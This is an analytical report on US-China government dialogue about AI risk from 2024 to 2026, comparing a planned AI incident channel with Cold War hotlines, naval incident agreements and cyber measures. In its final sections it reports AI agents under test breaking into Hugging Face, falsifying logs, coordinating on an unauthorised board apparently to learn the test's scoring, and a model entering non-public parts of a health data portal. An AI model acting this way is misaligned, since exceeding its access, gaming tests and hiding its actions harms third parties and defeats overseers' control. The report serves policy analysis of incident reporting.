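In Geneva the two sides agreed that AI brings opportunities and risks, that it needs global governance, and that they should keep talking. They didn't agree on who should govern it. China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel. The Americans wouldn't say whether they would discuss rules there, and preferred to talk about building "global consensus". Geopolitechs calls the meeting a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue", but describes it as a success that the two governments could discuss AI calmly when relations were so tense.

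The same writer had also taken part in several expert discussions and found a similar gap. American experts wanted to know whether China took the catastrophic risks of advanced models seriously. Many Chinese experts cared more about China's right to develop AI, and some thought their country was already ahead on regulation. Chinese law required companies to watermark AI content and evaluate the safety of their models, while the United States relied on voluntary promises from companies. Each group could therefore see the other country as the careless one.

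### The nuclear statement and the gap that followed

Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was their one substantive joint position on AI. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that the statement was "a breaking of the seal" and showed the two countries could do something on AI.

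In Lima, the leaders promised that a person would decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The newspaper describes a much larger promise, to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which also includes the sensors that detect an attack and the networks that carry orders. Under the Lima promise, a country could still use AI to sort satellite images of missile sites. The leaders did not say how much the person making the decision must understand about the AI's advice, and they set up no way for either country to check what the other was doing.

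The Lima meeting took place less than two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidency. Sullivan says he urged the incoming team to pick up the AI dialogue, but that their approach was "far more laissez-faire" and they didn't seem particularly interested. Xiao wrote in September 2026 that the two countries had held no official AI dialogue since Geneva.

Biden's team didn't hold a second round in its eight months in office after Geneva, although both sides had said they wanted one, so Trump's officials can't be the whole explanation for the gap. Many people in Washington also continued to oppose talks. In May 2026, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal discussions with China on AI governance, because they thought the winner of the AI race would take everything.

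### The return to talks

The White House was already changing its mind when Mehta said this. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model had led to quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel. Shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing, a senior American official said the White House wanted a channel, but that its form and formality were "yet to be determined".

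The two leaders agreed in Beijing to hold government talks on AI. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced this on 19 May, in a statement that Xinhua published as *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo said the two countries needed to work together to "promote the development and improve the governance of AI". The published statement doesn't mention Mythos, any particular risk, or the emergency channel that the Americans had gone to Beijing to seek. It also doesn't give a date or agenda, or name any ministries.

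The officials took four months to meet. Reuters reported on 21 July that the talks would probably take place before Xi's visit to Washington (cited in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026).

According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted to talk because it feared that Beijing was getting the upper hand in AI, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They also expected more American controls on Chinese AI. The suspicion that Sullivan had described evidently persisted despite the alarm over Mythos.

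### New York, September 2026

The Americans put Treasury secretary Scott Bessent in charge of the talks. According to the Chinese news site Guancha's summary of an Axios report, a senior official explained that Bessent and trade representative Jamieson Greer already handled most business with China. Bessent said beforehand that he wanted to discuss shared risks and keep the two countries' systems from splitting apart. He expected to cover closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

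In the same week, China's Foreign Ministry rejected American AI companies' calls to slow down and warned people not to "spread panic". So just before the first talks on AI risk in more than two years, neither government wanted to slow the technology down.

Bessent, Greer and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met on 20 September at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase in New York, as The Straits Times reported in *US Treasury's Bessent and China's He Lifeng meet ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Guancha said the agenda was flexible and they had several hours for AI, trade, rare earths and other economic issues, so they can't have discussed how AI models fail in much depth.

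The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had agreed to open a hotline or "incident line". According to Phoenix TV, a Hong Kong broadcaster, he said senior officials would discuss AI risks again in Shenzhen in about two months.

The Chinese Commerce Ministry was more reserved. On 24 September its spokesman said that He and Bessent had held a dialogue on AI and that the two sides had reached several points of consensus on trade. China Central Television's account of the briefing doesn't mention an incident line. Beijing may have been leaving the announcement to Xi, who was in Washington that week.

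In its full Chinese sentence, the ministry called the New York talks the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. Its use of "first dialogue" therefore doesn't conflict with journalists' earlier use of the phrase for the Geneva talks.

### Two texts and two names

Late on 25 September, the White House published the results of the Washington summit in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). About six hours later, Xinhua published *Urgent* (2026), a short English report of the Chinese version. The table compares that report with the American wording as Berkowitz gives it.

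| | White House wording, from Berkowitz | Chinese wording, from Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| The talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "a dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI)" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next meeting | By November | "in November" |
| The channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a communication channel for AI-related incidents" |
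| The technology's name | The two sides agreed to call it "super intelligence" or "SI" | No mention of this |

The governments clearly worked from a common draft. The main difference, in the last row, is that the White House said both sides had agreed on a name, while Xinhua's report doesn't mention this and uses "artificial intelligence (AI)". This is a reason for caution when one government reports an agreement that the other hasn't put in writing.

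The word "benefits" may prove more important. In Geneva the Americans wanted to discuss risk, while many Chinese experts cared more about the right to develop AI. A dialogue on "risks and benefits" can cover both. It also gives Chinese officials grounds to argue that access to advanced chips is one of the benefits, even though Greer had said chip controls were not part of the talks.

Neither side described the incidents in its text. Bessent was more specific on 10 November, when he spoke of a "direct channel" for "serious incidents", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Phoenix TV's report of his September interview describes a line for AI *anquan* incidents, which could mean accidents, attacks or both. The agreed wording is broader than any of these descriptions, and officials have not yet said publicly which description they will use.

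The two governments also agreed in Washington to speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). That work is separate from the AI channel, so it isn't obvious which line officials would use if, for example, an AI-controlled naval drone rammed a ship. CBS News says the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

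Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The September agreement was compatible with that, since it didn't require either country to slow down or change how it develops AI.

### Shenzhen and the military pledge

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November in Shenzhen. China's official summary of the meeting called for closer coordination to manage AI risks and keep the technology under human control, but didn't mention chips.

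The two governments seem to have made little progress on the incident channel since September, when they "agreed to establish" it. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says they agreed in principle to "explore" such a mechanism, and that its scope and operation remain unclear. The weaker wording may only be the journalist's, but neither government had publicly named a contact or a procedure. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told the newspaper that one measure of success would be whether officials could turn the leaders' earlier agreements into working arrangements.

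The most striking news from Shenzhen came from Bessent alone. On 20 November he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. He put the pledge in three ways, The Straits Times reported:

1. Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
2. SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
3. "No major military operation should be launched" without a human being involved.

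These versions would have very different effects. Suppose a general orders an attack on an air base, and AI-controlled drones choose on their own which aircraft to destroy. The attack satisfies the third version because the general launched it. It breaks the first because the drones made military decisions with no human involved. Whether it breaks the second depends on whether choosing targets counts as part of a "major" action.

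Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* compares Bessent's account with the Chinese readout, which mentioned no limits on military systems. The readout doesn't contradict Bessent, but readers could not infer his pledge from it.

Xi may have agreed to the pledge in private and chosen not to publish it. Or he may have repeated his usual phrase about human control, and Bessent may have understood it as a promise about weapons. There isn't enough public evidence to tell. Both governments published the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. The pledge is broader, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

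TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its opponents. He thinks commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the AI recommends unless the limits are clear. An officer could approve every recommendation within seconds and still technically be "involved".

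### The dialogue planned for 27 November

In the September texts, the two sides promised another round of the dialogue in or by November. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that they had confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing it within the trade consultation mechanism. It said officials had met in person and online to discuss the agenda and attendees. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026) still wrote in the Chinese business outlet Caixin that the next dialogue was set for November.

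As of 4 December, no one seems to have reported in English or Chinese that the meeting took place, and neither government seems to have announced a postponement.

The Chinese Commerce Ministry sometimes announces such meetings quickly. Officials from the two countries discussed farm trade in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the ministry announced it the next day, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. But the ministry took six days to announce a video meeting that the new Board of Trade held on 13 November. A week without an announcement therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that the AI round didn't happen on time.

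There are several innocent explanations. The date was the day after Thanksgiving, which is awkward for an American delegation. Officials could have met quietly at a lower level. They might have decided that the Shenzhen summit was enough for November, since Bessent had said in September that the AI talks would continue there. But the summit lasted about an hour and also covered trade and Iran, so it couldn't have replaced a detailed exchange on model testing.

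The leaders will probably have another chance to explain in December. China's ambassador to South Korea, Dai Bing, said on 26 November that Xi was "highly likely" to attend the Group of 20 summit, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese envoy warns US-Korea alliance shouldn't become 'tool' against China* (2026). Sky News Arabia reports that Trump and Xi plan to meet at the summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which would be their fourth meeting of the year.

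Neither government appears to have published an AI agenda for the Miami summit, and trade may leave little or no time for the subject. American agencies have warned companies that new Chinese regulations could lead to their assets being seized, and the Chinese Commerce Ministry has accused Washington of double standards. The trade truce also expires less than four weeks after the summit.

### What changed between Geneva and New York

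Officials met in both Geneva and New York to work out the purpose of talks that their leaders had agreed to hold some months earlier.

| | Geneva, May 2024 | New York, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared scare | None | Mythos |
| Real incidents | None comparable | Break-ins by AI agents |
| Agenda | Runaway AI and misuse for the Americans, export controls for the Chinese | Shared risks and an incident line, with chip controls excluded, according to Greer |
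| Lead officials | Foreign Ministry; National Security Council and State Department | Vice-premier for trade; Treasury |
| Result | A promise to keep talking | Agreement on an incident line |

Each of these changes could plausibly have helped, but there are difficulties with all of them.

Geopolitechs predicted in 2024 that governments might agree on strict rules after an AI disaster like Chernobyl. Mythos fits that prediction fairly well, although it was a warning rather than a disaster and led to talks rather than strict rules. But the two countries may have feared different things. American officials saw a model that could break into banks and hospitals. Remler says that Mythos impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair" because they doubted that they could catch up. A Chinese official might therefore want talks because Mythos was dangerous or because it showed that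 China was behind the United States.

The leaders agreed to talk in May, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so the break-in can't explain why the talks resumed. It may have made officials more serious about an incident line, but the White House already wanted a channel in May, and Xi had shown interest in one in 2023.

The agenda in New York went beyond an incident line, which is a much narrower subject than the future of runaway AI. Bessent also wanted to discuss open and closed models, and the meeting covered tariffs and rare earths.

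As a vice-premier, He Lifeng had far more authority than the head of a Foreign Ministry department. He Lifeng and Bessent were also negotiating over trade, and neither would have wanted a quarrel over AI to spoil those talks. This could have made them more willing to agree on a line, or just more willing to announce one.

The comparison can't show which change mattered, because Geneva had none of the four conditions in the table and New York had all of them. Even if no other conditions matter, the ones required for talks to succeed could be any of 15 (2⁴ − 1) combinations, such as the scare alone or the scare and the agenda together.

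The table also omits some conditions. By September 2026 the United States had a different president, and the two countries had a trade truce and far more frequent summits. The Geneva talks took place six months before an American presidential election, when Biden's officials had a reason to look tough on China. Adding just these four conditions raises the number of possible combinations to 255.

The Lima statement is limited evidence that a narrow subject can sometimes be enough for an agreement. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on a position about a very narrow subject without a shared scare, a comparable AI incident or an AI dialogue led by trade officials. But the leaders handled that one themselves, and neither had to set anything up afterwards. An incident channel is a harder test because it needs staff and procedures.

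It is too early to call New York a success and Geneva a failure. Both governments left Geneva saying they wanted to continue, but then held no official AI talks for two years. In 2026 they went further and put a channel and a date for the next round in writing. If the November round didn't take place and the channel still has no contacts, the two cases differ less than they appeared to in September.

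## What earlier channels between rivals show

The US-China incident channel has no track record yet, but rivals have run similar arrangements since the 1960s. Four of them are useful tests of the three views. In each, the two governments left a serious disagreement unresolved and later went through a crisis.

### The hotline of 1963

American and Soviet officials made almost no progress when they first tried to negotiate measures against nuclear war. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, writes that the talks revealed "divergent perceptions of problems and risks" and that the two governments had different goals. By 1958 someone had suggested a direct line between the capitals, without success.

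During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to arrive, while both men were trying to avoid a nuclear war. The United States proposed a direct line that December, the Soviet Union accepted the following April, and they signed a memorandum in June 1963. They still disagreed about most of arms control. This is good evidence that rivals can agree on a step without agreeing on the reasons for it, although these two had just been frightened by the same crisis.

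The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) reserved the line between the American and Soviet governments for "use in time of emergency" but didn't define an emergency. It was much more specific about equipment, with each government promising the other four sets of telegraph terminals and a year's supply of spare parts. According to the Federation of American Scientists, which reproduces the memorandum, American officials thought the line might be for a military crisis that threatened either country and moved too fast for normal consultation. The two governments didn't specify any occasions for using the line until 1971, when they listed some in an agreement on nuclear accidents.

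The leaders sent nothing of substance over it for almost four years. The first real message came on 5 June 1967, when Israel went to war with its Arab neighbours. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* counts 20 messages by the end of the war on 10 June. The United States backed Israel, and the Soviet Union backed Egypt and Syria. In his *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* of 6 June, Lyndon Johnson complained that Soviet press and radio were accusing the United States of taking part in the aggression.

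Two days later, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, near the Egyptian coast, and Israel soon apologised for what it said was a mistake. The US Sixth Fleet had ordered eight armed planes to the scene before anyone in Washington knew who the attackers were. Moscow could have taken this as the United States joining the war. According to declassified documents in Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, Johnson's message explaining the flight left Washington at 11:17 a.m. and reached Moscow seven minutes later. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, replied within about an hour that he had passed it to Egypt's president. Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow called the exchange "one reason the link was created".

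Johnson's hotline message was late and slightly inaccurate. An American diplomat had telephoned the Soviet embassy with the same news an hour earlier, and the fleet had ordered its planes to turn back more than half an hour before Johnson explained why they were coming. Johnson wrote that the planes were only going to investigate, but their original orders had allowed them to destroy the attackers. Kosygin took "Liberty" to be a type of ship. The message could still help because it was about planes that the Soviets could watch for themselves.

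The line was less calming on 10 June, when Kosygin used it to warn that Soviet action might bring the two countries into "a clash, which will lead to a grave catastrophe" if Israel didn't stop within hours. Johnson responded by sending the Sixth Fleet towards Syria. Miller concludes that a hotline is only a conduit, which leaders can use to threaten as easily as to reassure. Jimmy Carter later said that he had used it for the toughest message of his presidency, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Even so, when Miller wrote in 2020, the line had operated continuously since 1963, through several changes of technology.

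### Rules for ships

In the 1960s, American and Soviet crews bumped each other's ships and practised attacks on them. The United States proposed talks in March 1968. That May, a Soviet bomber made several close passes over an American aircraft carrier, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone on the bomber. The Soviet Union accepted the offer of talks in 1970.

The resulting Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 is about conduct. The two navies did not try to settle who had rights to which waters, or to limit the size of either fleet. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, says they needed only two nine-day sessions because naval staffs handled the talks, away from the political limelight. The Federation of American Scientists lists the main rules:

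- Ships avoid collisions, and a ship that is spying on another keeps a safe distance.
- Crews don't simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights on their bridges.
- Pilots don't perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them.
- Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft.

Officers report incidents through the naval attachés at the two embassies, and the navies meet every year to review them. At the first review they found a gap in the rules, and in 1973 they extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships.

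The rules name particular acts, but some of the wording is loose. Ships must stay "well clear" of each other, for example, but the rules don't specify a distance. The annual meetings helped officers work out what the rules required, case by case. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at a meeting, "those practices stopped". The Americans also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained.

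Incidents between the American and Soviet navies probably fell after the agreement, although the numerical evidence is weak. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, repeats another writer's figure that they dropped from 100 a year to 40 within two years. Lehman said in 1985 that they were "way down", but he was praising his own navy's agreement. The historian David Winkler also found a dramatic decline in their number and severity, according to an Air University review of his book. American-Soviet relations were improving in the early 1970s, which may explain part of the decline. The war of October 1973 tested the agreement harder, because nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides. Pedrozo says no serious incident occurred between them.

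The annual review of the Incidents at Sea Agreement almost lapsed in 1980. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, and the Americans then accused Soviet ships and planes of breaking the rules eight times in April while the American ship Harlan County was observing a Soviet exercise. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) reports that the head of the US Navy considered postponing the May meeting in Moscow. A Pentagon lawyer, M. J. Cifrino, replied that the Soviets could then claim the United States had breached the agreement and demand to renegotiate it. Cifrino also argued that the violations were a reason to attend, because the meeting was the place to complain about them.

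The Americans went but refused the lavish social programme. The Soviet officers were offended and kept reminding their guests that it wasn't the Soviet navy that had invaded Afghanistan. Reviews continued through the early 1980s with plainer entertainment, such as a trip to a home and garden shop in Virginia for the visiting Soviets in 1981.

The agreement applied only on the high seas. In February 1988, two American warships entered waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union considered its own, to assert a right of passage that Moscow rejected, and Soviet ships deliberately bumped them. The two navies had been able to set aside the question of rights on the open ocean, where both wanted to move freely, but not near the coast, where they disagreed about whether the Americans should be there at all.

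After a Russian fighter did a barrel roll over an American reconnaissance plane in 2016, *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) still called such episodes "rare hiccups". *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (U.S. Navy, 2021) reports a meeting in May 2021 under the Incidents at Sea agreement. Russia invaded Ukraine nine months later, and neither navy seems to have announced a meeting since.

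### The US-China maritime talks

China and the United States disagree about what foreign militaries may do in the waters where their forces meet. A country controls fishing and minerals in its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. The United States says the law of the sea allows foreign navies to conduct surveys and surveillance there. China says that American spy planes and survey ships in its zone threaten its security.

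In January 1998 the US and Chinese defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), which created a forum for discussing this dispute. UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. and China have established a bilateral forum to resolve differences* quotes its purpose as "a stable channel for consultations". In the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (1998), the ministries recognise a need for "common understanding" of what their forces do. The agreement left out the detailed rules of conduct that the Americans and Soviets had adopted.

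On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane about 70 miles off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The American crew made an emergency landing on Hainan, and China held them for eleven days. American diplomats telephoned Chinese officials for hours before they got an answer. The MMCA didn't help because it provided for meetings between officers but not for an emergency line. The two sides used it afterwards to hold a special meeting in Guam that September and another in Beijing in December. At their annual meeting in April 2002, they "identified common ground and remaining differences", according to the Office of International Information Programs (2002).

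In March 2009, three Chinese government vessels and two Chinese cargo ships harassed an American surveillance ship, the Impeccable. The cargo ships tried to snag its towed cable, then stopped in front of it and forced it to make an emergency stop. Pedrozo, a retired navy captain who took part in work on the MMCA, uses the incident to argue against a Soviet-style agreement with China, because such an agreement binds navies and most of the harassment between 2005 and 2009 came from civilian agencies and private boats. He also thinks the two countries' readings of the law "cannot be reconciled". Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* supports a binding agreement, arguing that negotiating one would force both governments to confront their different readings.

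The meetings have depended on politics. The U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2021) announced a round by video in December 2021. In August 2022, China cancelled the MMCA meetings and stopped the climate talks to protest Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. VOV World's *US, China resume negotiations on operational safety* reports that the meetings resumed in Honolulu in April 2024, after a gap of more than two years. Five months earlier, Biden and Xi had agreed at Woodside to restore military contacts.

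During the gap, China also refused a call from US defence secretary Lloyd Austin to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Austin had asked for the call on 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. The two ministries had agreed on a secure telephone link in 2008, so a lack of equipment wasn't the reason.

What each party thought the meetings were for may explain this record better than rivalry does, although the record is the best evidence for the view that rivalry is the obstacle. Chinese officials stopped talks on the safety of ships and planes over a politician's unrelated visit. But the Soviet Union and the United States were at least as hostile in 1980, and their navies still met. Cifrino thought of the naval review as a way to get complaints answered, so cancelling it would have hurt the Americans. If Chinese officials treat military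 contacts as part of the whole relationship, as they seem to treat the AI talks, cancelling them is a natural way to show that the relationship is bad.

The Soviet navy also had its own reason to keep meeting. Pedrozo points out that the agreement gave it prestige at home, since the Soviet army had no such relationship with the Americans. The MMCA gives China less reason to attend. If Beijing thinks American spy planes shouldn't be off its coast at all, it may see a meeting that makes their flights safer as a favour to Washington.

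The MMCA has done better recently. In November 2024, China refused a meeting between the defence ministers because of American arms sales to Taiwan, but the maritime talks went ahead, according to Nghien cuu Bien Dong's *US-China Maritime Military Consultative Agreement (MMCA) 2024*. It attributes this to the MMCA's flexible, non-binding form and its low rank. CGTN (2026) reports that officers met again in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May 2026. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, use the MMCA as a model for AI talks because they think such dialogues can last if they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides.

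### The cyber measures of 2013

The American and Russian governments disagreed over terms in a way that closely resembles the dispute over *anquan*. Russian officials spoke of "information security", which covers computer networks and also content, such as foreign propaganda that might unsettle a country. American officials spoke of "cybersecurity", which covers networks and data, and worried that accepting the Russian term would help governments justify censorship. The Carnegie Endowment's *US-Russia Relations in the Sphere of Information Security* (2013) reflects the broader view. It discusses American dominance of the "information sphere" and covers hacking under "information policy".

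The White House's *Joint Statement by President Barack Obama and President Vladimir V. Putin* (2013) avoids both terms and refers to threats "to or in the use of" information and communications technologies (ICTs). An American could read that as hacking, and a Russian could read it as also covering propaganda, because spreading propaganda online uses these technologies.

They agreed on three measures. The first two appear in Arms Control Law's *Call Me, Maybe* (2013):

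1. The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical information about malware.
2. Each government could send formal questions about cyber incidents "of national concern" through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which the two countries had used since 1987.
3. The White House cybersecurity coordinator and the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council would have a secure voice line, according to the Atlantic Council.

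The US-Russia cybersecurity hotline was meant to keep what the White House called "a misunderstood cyber incident" from causing a crisis, according to SecurityWeek's *Russia and US Setup Cybersecurity Hotline to Prevent Accidental Cyberwar*. The case for an AI incident channel is almost the same.

The two governments also set up a working group, which met in Washington in November 2013. The White House gave it a long, neutral title about threats to and in the use of information and communications technologies. A report from the US-Russia commission that oversaw the group, which The American Presidency Project reproduces, calls its subject "information security". The choice of words evidently mattered less once the group existed. But the United States suspended the commission's work in spring 2014 because Russia had annexed Crimea, so the group had little time to achieve anything.

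The crisis arrangements continued after the meetings stopped. At the end of October 2016, about a week before the American presidential election, the Obama administration used the nuclear centre to send a warning about Russian interference in the vote. The Russian government denied responsibility. American officials later said that they had seen no rise in cyberattacks on election day, but nobody outside the Russian government can say whether the warning contributed to that. In December, Obama expelled 35 Russian officials and imposed sanctions on Russian intelligence agencies.

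The channel delivered the message, but on the American account there was no misunderstanding to clear up, because Russian intelligence had deliberately stolen Democratic officials' emails and arranged for their publication. The case also exposed the old dispute over terms. American officials considered stealing the emails a breach of cybersecurity, but publishing them to influence voters was a matter of content, which those officials had wanted to keep out of the discussion. The neutral wording of 2013 had let the governments start without settling whether content was covered, and the first major case involved both theft and content.

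### The four channels compared

| | Hotline, 1963 | Incidents at Sea, 1972 | MMCA, 1998 | Cyber measures, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any emergency | Conduct of ships and planes on and over the high seas | Air and maritime safety | Malware and serious cyber incidents |
| Shared definition | None at first; some occasions for use specified in 1971 | Particular acts, some in loose terms | No agreed reading of rights in coastal zones | Neutral term, with content left unsettled |
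| Who uses it | Leaders | Naval officers | Military officers | Technical teams and security officials |
| Regular meetings | None | Yearly | At least yearly, with gaps | Working group, suspended in 2014 |
| Survival in crisis | In use in 1967 and after Afghanistan | Reviews continued after Afghanistan; none apparent since Ukraine | Used after the 2001 collision; cancelled in 2022 | Warning sent in 2016, after meetings had stopped |

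In all four cases, the governments started before they had agreed on every important term, which counts against the view that shared definitions must come first. But the agreement with the most exact rules also has the best record of reducing incidents, which suggests that clear terms matter more for promises about conduct than for telephone lines.

Notices of missile launches fit this pattern, since it is fairly easy to agree on what counts as a launch. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, find that "modest and clearly defined" agreements to announce launches in advance have lasted, even though Russia and the United States now have no treaty limiting their nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972.

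Leaving a disagreement aside also seems to work better when the disagreement isn't about the events the channel handles. Americans and Soviets could disagree about coastal waters and still avoid collisions in mid-ocean. The United States and China disagree about the waters where their planes encounter each other, so the dispute comes up at nearly every meeting.

For AI, this means the two governments could probably discuss an agent that had shut down a hospital without settling whether political speech is a safety risk. They would find it much harder to avoid that question if the agent had flooded a country with forged videos of its leaders.

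### How far ships resemble AI systems

The maritime cases make incident channels look easier than they would be with AI. Ships and planes are visible, move slowly compared with software, and usually carry their country's markings. After an encounter, both crews know that it happened, and the argument is about who was at fault. An AI incident may leave no visible sign, so a government could suffer an attack like the one on Hugging Face, where the agents falsified logs, and not find out for weeks.

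Johnson used the hotline to explain planes that the Soviets were likely to notice anyway, so he had little to lose by mentioning them. We can't infer from the hotline's record how often governments would report an accident that nobody else had noticed.

Navies also obey orders, so when Lehman's officers complained about a Soviet practice, Soviet admirals could stop it. But a company may build and run the AI system that causes an incident, and its government may learn of the problem late or not at all. The closest parallel in the four cases is the Chinese cargo ships of 2009, although government vessels were directing them. Rules for reporting nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks may be a closer match, since they also deal with dangers that can begin outside government.

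The cyber measures are the best analogy of the four because cyberattacks are also hard to see and easy to deny, but they produced the fewest results. In 1967 the Soviets could check for themselves where Johnson's planes were, but in 2016 the channel gave the two governments no way to settle their disagreement about who had carried out the attack.

Speed is another difference. Kosygin's answer on the Liberty took about an hour, quick enough for planes crossing part of the Mediterranean. An AI agent that can copy itself to other computers could do a great deal in that time. Engineers would need to talk directly in the meantime, as the computer emergency teams were supposed to do under the 2013 measures.

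### The channels that failed early

Channels that last are easier to study than channels that fail early, because they leave more records and more people to interview. Miller's history of hotlines mentions several disappointments, mostly in footnotes. Richard Nixon inaugurated a line to Japan in 1972, and Miller found no later reference to it. India and China agreed on a hotline in 2010, but disagreements over the details delayed it, and it still appeared to be pending ten years later. The line between the Indian and Pakistani foreign ministries was reportedly moribund. In June 2016, the United States and China promised to create a cybercrime hotline by that September, and there is little public sign of what became of it.

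Studying only the channels that lasted can mislead people about why they lasted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rivals set up 40 channels, 30 with yearly meetings and 10 without, and that half of each group failed early. The meetings made no difference to survival, but a historian who studied only the 20 survivors would find that 15 held yearly meetings and could easily conclude that meetings keep a channel alive.

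The same caution applies to the naval attachés and annual reviews that Winkler considers essential to the Incidents at Sea Agreement. He has good evidence of how they helped, such as the argument over the 1980 meeting, but a failed agreement might have had them too. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) reduce this problem in their study of arms control and AI by comparing failures with successes. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for incident channels. It would require a list of all the channels that governments announced and then neglected.

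The hotline between India and China may be the most relevant precedent. The two governments agreed they wanted it but then got stuck on the arrangements, which is roughly where the United States and China are now with AI.

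## What an AI incident channel requires both sides to agree on

Before an American official can warn a Chinese one about a runaway AI agent, somebody has to notice the agent, tell the government and decide the incident warrants a call. The two governments could arrange most of this without agreeing on what AI risk is. Two incidents from 2026 help show which parts they would have to agree on.

### The incidents of 2026

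Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers from many countries share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI learned only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published an investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

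The Australian incident happened in June. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government health data portal, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model reached records about individual patients.

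Neither incident had a known Chinese victim, so it isn't obvious that a US-China channel would have carried a message about either of them.

### From detection to response

Incident reporting starts inside a company. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to determine that its agents were responsible, and by then the victim had publicly disclosed it. An agreement between governments wouldn't have helped OpenAI notice sooner.

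The company then has to tell its own government. Industry analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. The domestic rules don't have to match. If American companies had to report more kinds of events than Chinese companies did, American officials would just have more reports to sort through.

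Officials next compare the report with the notification threshold. The two governments need the same threshold only if they want a duty to notify. Otherwise each could decide for itself what the other ought to know. That would be quick to set up, but neither government could learn anything from the other's silence. If Beijing didn't call, Washington couldn't tell whether nothing had happened or Chinese officials had applied a different threshold. Even a shared threshold would depend on good faith, because the September arrangement has no enforcement or verification (War on the Rocks, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026).

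A named office then sends the message. Al-Sayed (2026) notes in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that people often suggest the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers of 1987 as a model. The American and Russian centres still operate around the clock. Their staff have mostly exchanged routine arms control notices in agreed formats, so they don't have to invent a procedure during a crisis. Al-Sayed thinks Trump and Xi could follow the model if they avoid its limitations.

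The receiving office confirms that the message arrived and asks questions. Officials don't need a theory of AI risk to ask "Is it still running?" or "Which addresses should we block?"

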